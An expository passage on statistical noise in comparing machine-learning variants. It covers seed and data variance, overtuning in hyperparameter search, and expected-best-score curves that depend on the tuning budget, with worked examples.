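Clean test data remove the excess from the score, but a ranking based on one test score per variant is still noisy. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources of this noise in five deep-learning tasks. They changed one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, and held the rest fixed. The choice of data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the initial weights. Papers that report an average over several seeds usually vary only the initial weights, so they miss the largest source of variance.

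Ideally, a researcher would repeat everything k times, including the search. With T trials per search, that takes about k × T training runs. Searching once and then retraining k times with the chosen setting is faster, since it takes only about k + T runs. In one set of experiments, this reduced the time for 100 repeats from 1,070 hours to 21.

The retrained models all inherit the luck of the single search, so their scores are correlated. If each score has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

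v/k + ρv(k − 1)/k

The first part shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρv. With ρ = 0.1, even an unlimited number of retrainings gives no more precision than ten independent ones.

Varying more sources of randomness between retrainings makes their results less correlated. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, 100 retrainings were at most as informative as about two full repeats, each with its own hyperparameter search. When they also varied the data split and every other source of randomness except the search, 100 retrainings were as informative as two to 100 full repeats, depending on the task, and needed no extra compute.

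They also proposed comparing variants A and B by a different measure, how often A would win if someone ran both again. They suggested calling A better only if the evidence rules out an even chance and is compatible with A winning at least 75% of the time.

In the RTE results from the 36,000-model experiment, RoBERTa ranked first with an average of 73.6%, and DeBERTa second with 73.1%. Their standard deviations between repeats were 1.88 and 1.75 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If the scores are roughly normal and independent, RoBERTa would beat DeBERTa about 58% of the time, well short of the 75% this standard requires. It would beat XLNet, which averaged 68.5%, about 95% of the time.

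Bouthillier and colleagues tested their rule in simulations with 50 repeats per method. The rule missed about 30% of the improvements that met the 75% standard, and when there was no improvement, it wrongly detected one about 5% of the time. Comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% of those improvements and wrongly detected one about 10% of the time.

Comparing averages against a fixed threshold missed about 90% of real improvements, meaning those where the better method wins at least 75% of the time. The threshold was the size of a typical published improvement, about two standard deviations of a single run. When two methods are equally noisy, a lead of just under one standard deviation is enough to win 75% of the time, so the threshold required about twice the necessary lead. A test that adjusts to the noise and the number of repeats would have done better.

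### When tuning makes a variant worse

Noise can also make the search choose a worse setting than one it had already found. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines overtuning as the test error of the final setting minus the lowest test error among the settings that ranked first on validation data at some point in the search. To allow comparison across tasks, the paper divides this difference by the largest improvement in test error that any of those settings achieved over the default or first trial.

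Suppose the default has a test error of 20%. After eight trials, the setting with the best validation score has a test error of 16%, but a later setting with a slightly better validation score replaces it and has a test error of 17%. The search has lost one of the four percentage points it had gained, so relative overtuning is 0.25. If the later setting had a test error of 21%, relative overtuning would be 1.25, and the default would have been the better choice. This can happen even if the default is among the trials, because including it guarantees only that the chosen setting's validation score is at least as good as the default's.

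Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in the search records of seven earlier studies, all based on random search or fixed grids. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gains. About 10% ended with a setting worse than the default or first trial.

These shares leave out the 38.5% of searches in which no leading setting improved the test score by more than 0.001. Some of those may also have ended below their starting point, so the share for all searches could be higher or lower than 10%. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15% of searches ended worse than they began.

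In 14,400 searches on small datasets, overtuning became more likely as the number of trials grew, though the effect levelled off. More data or better validation made it less likely. Repeating 5-fold cross-validation five times lowered the odds of any overtuning by about 38% compared with a single validation set, and having 5,000 examples instead of 500 lowered them by about 47%.

The odds also depended on the model, and were about five times as high for CatBoost as for elastic net. Even with equal budgets and identical validation data, a flexible variant can therefore fall further short of its best achievable performance than a simple one, especially on small datasets.

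The evidence on Bayesian optimisation is mixed. With 250 trials per search, the two Bayesian tuners that Schneider and colleagues examined were slightly more likely than random search to overtune, but they lost less when they did. One of them also found settings that did significantly better on test data. In another study they cite, Bayesian optimisation widened the gap between validation and test scores but still gave slightly better test scores. The warning that adaptive tuners inflate scores may therefore be correct, but it may not be a reason to avoid them if the final score comes from fresh data.

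Other remedies help less reliably than better validation. Stopping a Bayesian search early reduced overtuning only a little. Drawing a new validation split for each trial helped with a single validation set and AUC as the score, but slightly increased overtuning overall across the conditions tested. A researcher using a Gaussian process can also choose the setting with the best predicted score instead of the best observed one, which gives less weight to one lucky result. The Bayesian searches in this dataset did not use that option.

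### Winners that depend on the tuning budget

A comparison that reports one tuned score per variant describes one budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, suggest plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. For random search, the trials already run are enough to estimate the whole curve. If F(v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and F⁻(v) the share that scored less than v, the expected best of n trials is

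Σ v × (F(v)ⁿ − F⁻(v)ⁿ)

summed over the different scores. The bracket is the probability that the best of n trials is exactly v: all n must score v or less, but not all can score below v.

In an invented example, half of variant A's settings score 78 and half score 80. Variant B is harder to tune, so 80% of its settings score 70 and 20% score 82. The formula gives 80 − 2 × 0.5ⁿ for A and 82 − 12 × 0.8ⁿ for B:

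| Trials | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| 8 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| 20 | 80.0 | 81.9 |

A is the better choice for someone who can afford five trials, and B for someone who can afford 20.

Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern when they classified film reviews into five levels of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten trials, and a convolutional network was ahead after that. After 50 trials each, the best validation score was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. Logistic regression would keep its lead for longer if the models were compared by training time instead of number of trials, because it trained in 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor.

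Another of their experiments compared three ways of representing words, given different amounts of tuning time. Fixed word vectors did best with less than two hours. With between about six hours and a day, the best choice was ELMo, a pretrained language model, with its weights frozen. With ten days, it was better to train ELMo's weights as well.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. The bias arises partly because the formula samples the observed scores with replacement. With 50 observed trials, 36% of such samples of 50 omit the best trial, so the curve ends below the best score the search reached.

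The curves also depend on the search space, and they show validation scores, which are inflated by selection. The formula assumes independent trials, so it does not apply to Bayesian optimisation. A researcher using a Bayesian tuner can instead run several searches and average the best score so far at each number of trials.

Papers often omit even basic information about tuning budgets. Of 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges searched.

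When two models are tuned with different budgets, the comparison may support a conclusion only if the model with the smaller budget wins. Dodge and colleagues give the example of the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned with 1,500 trials. If a new model beats it after 50 trials, the smaller budget cannot explain the win. If the new model loses, either the architecture or the budget could be the reason.
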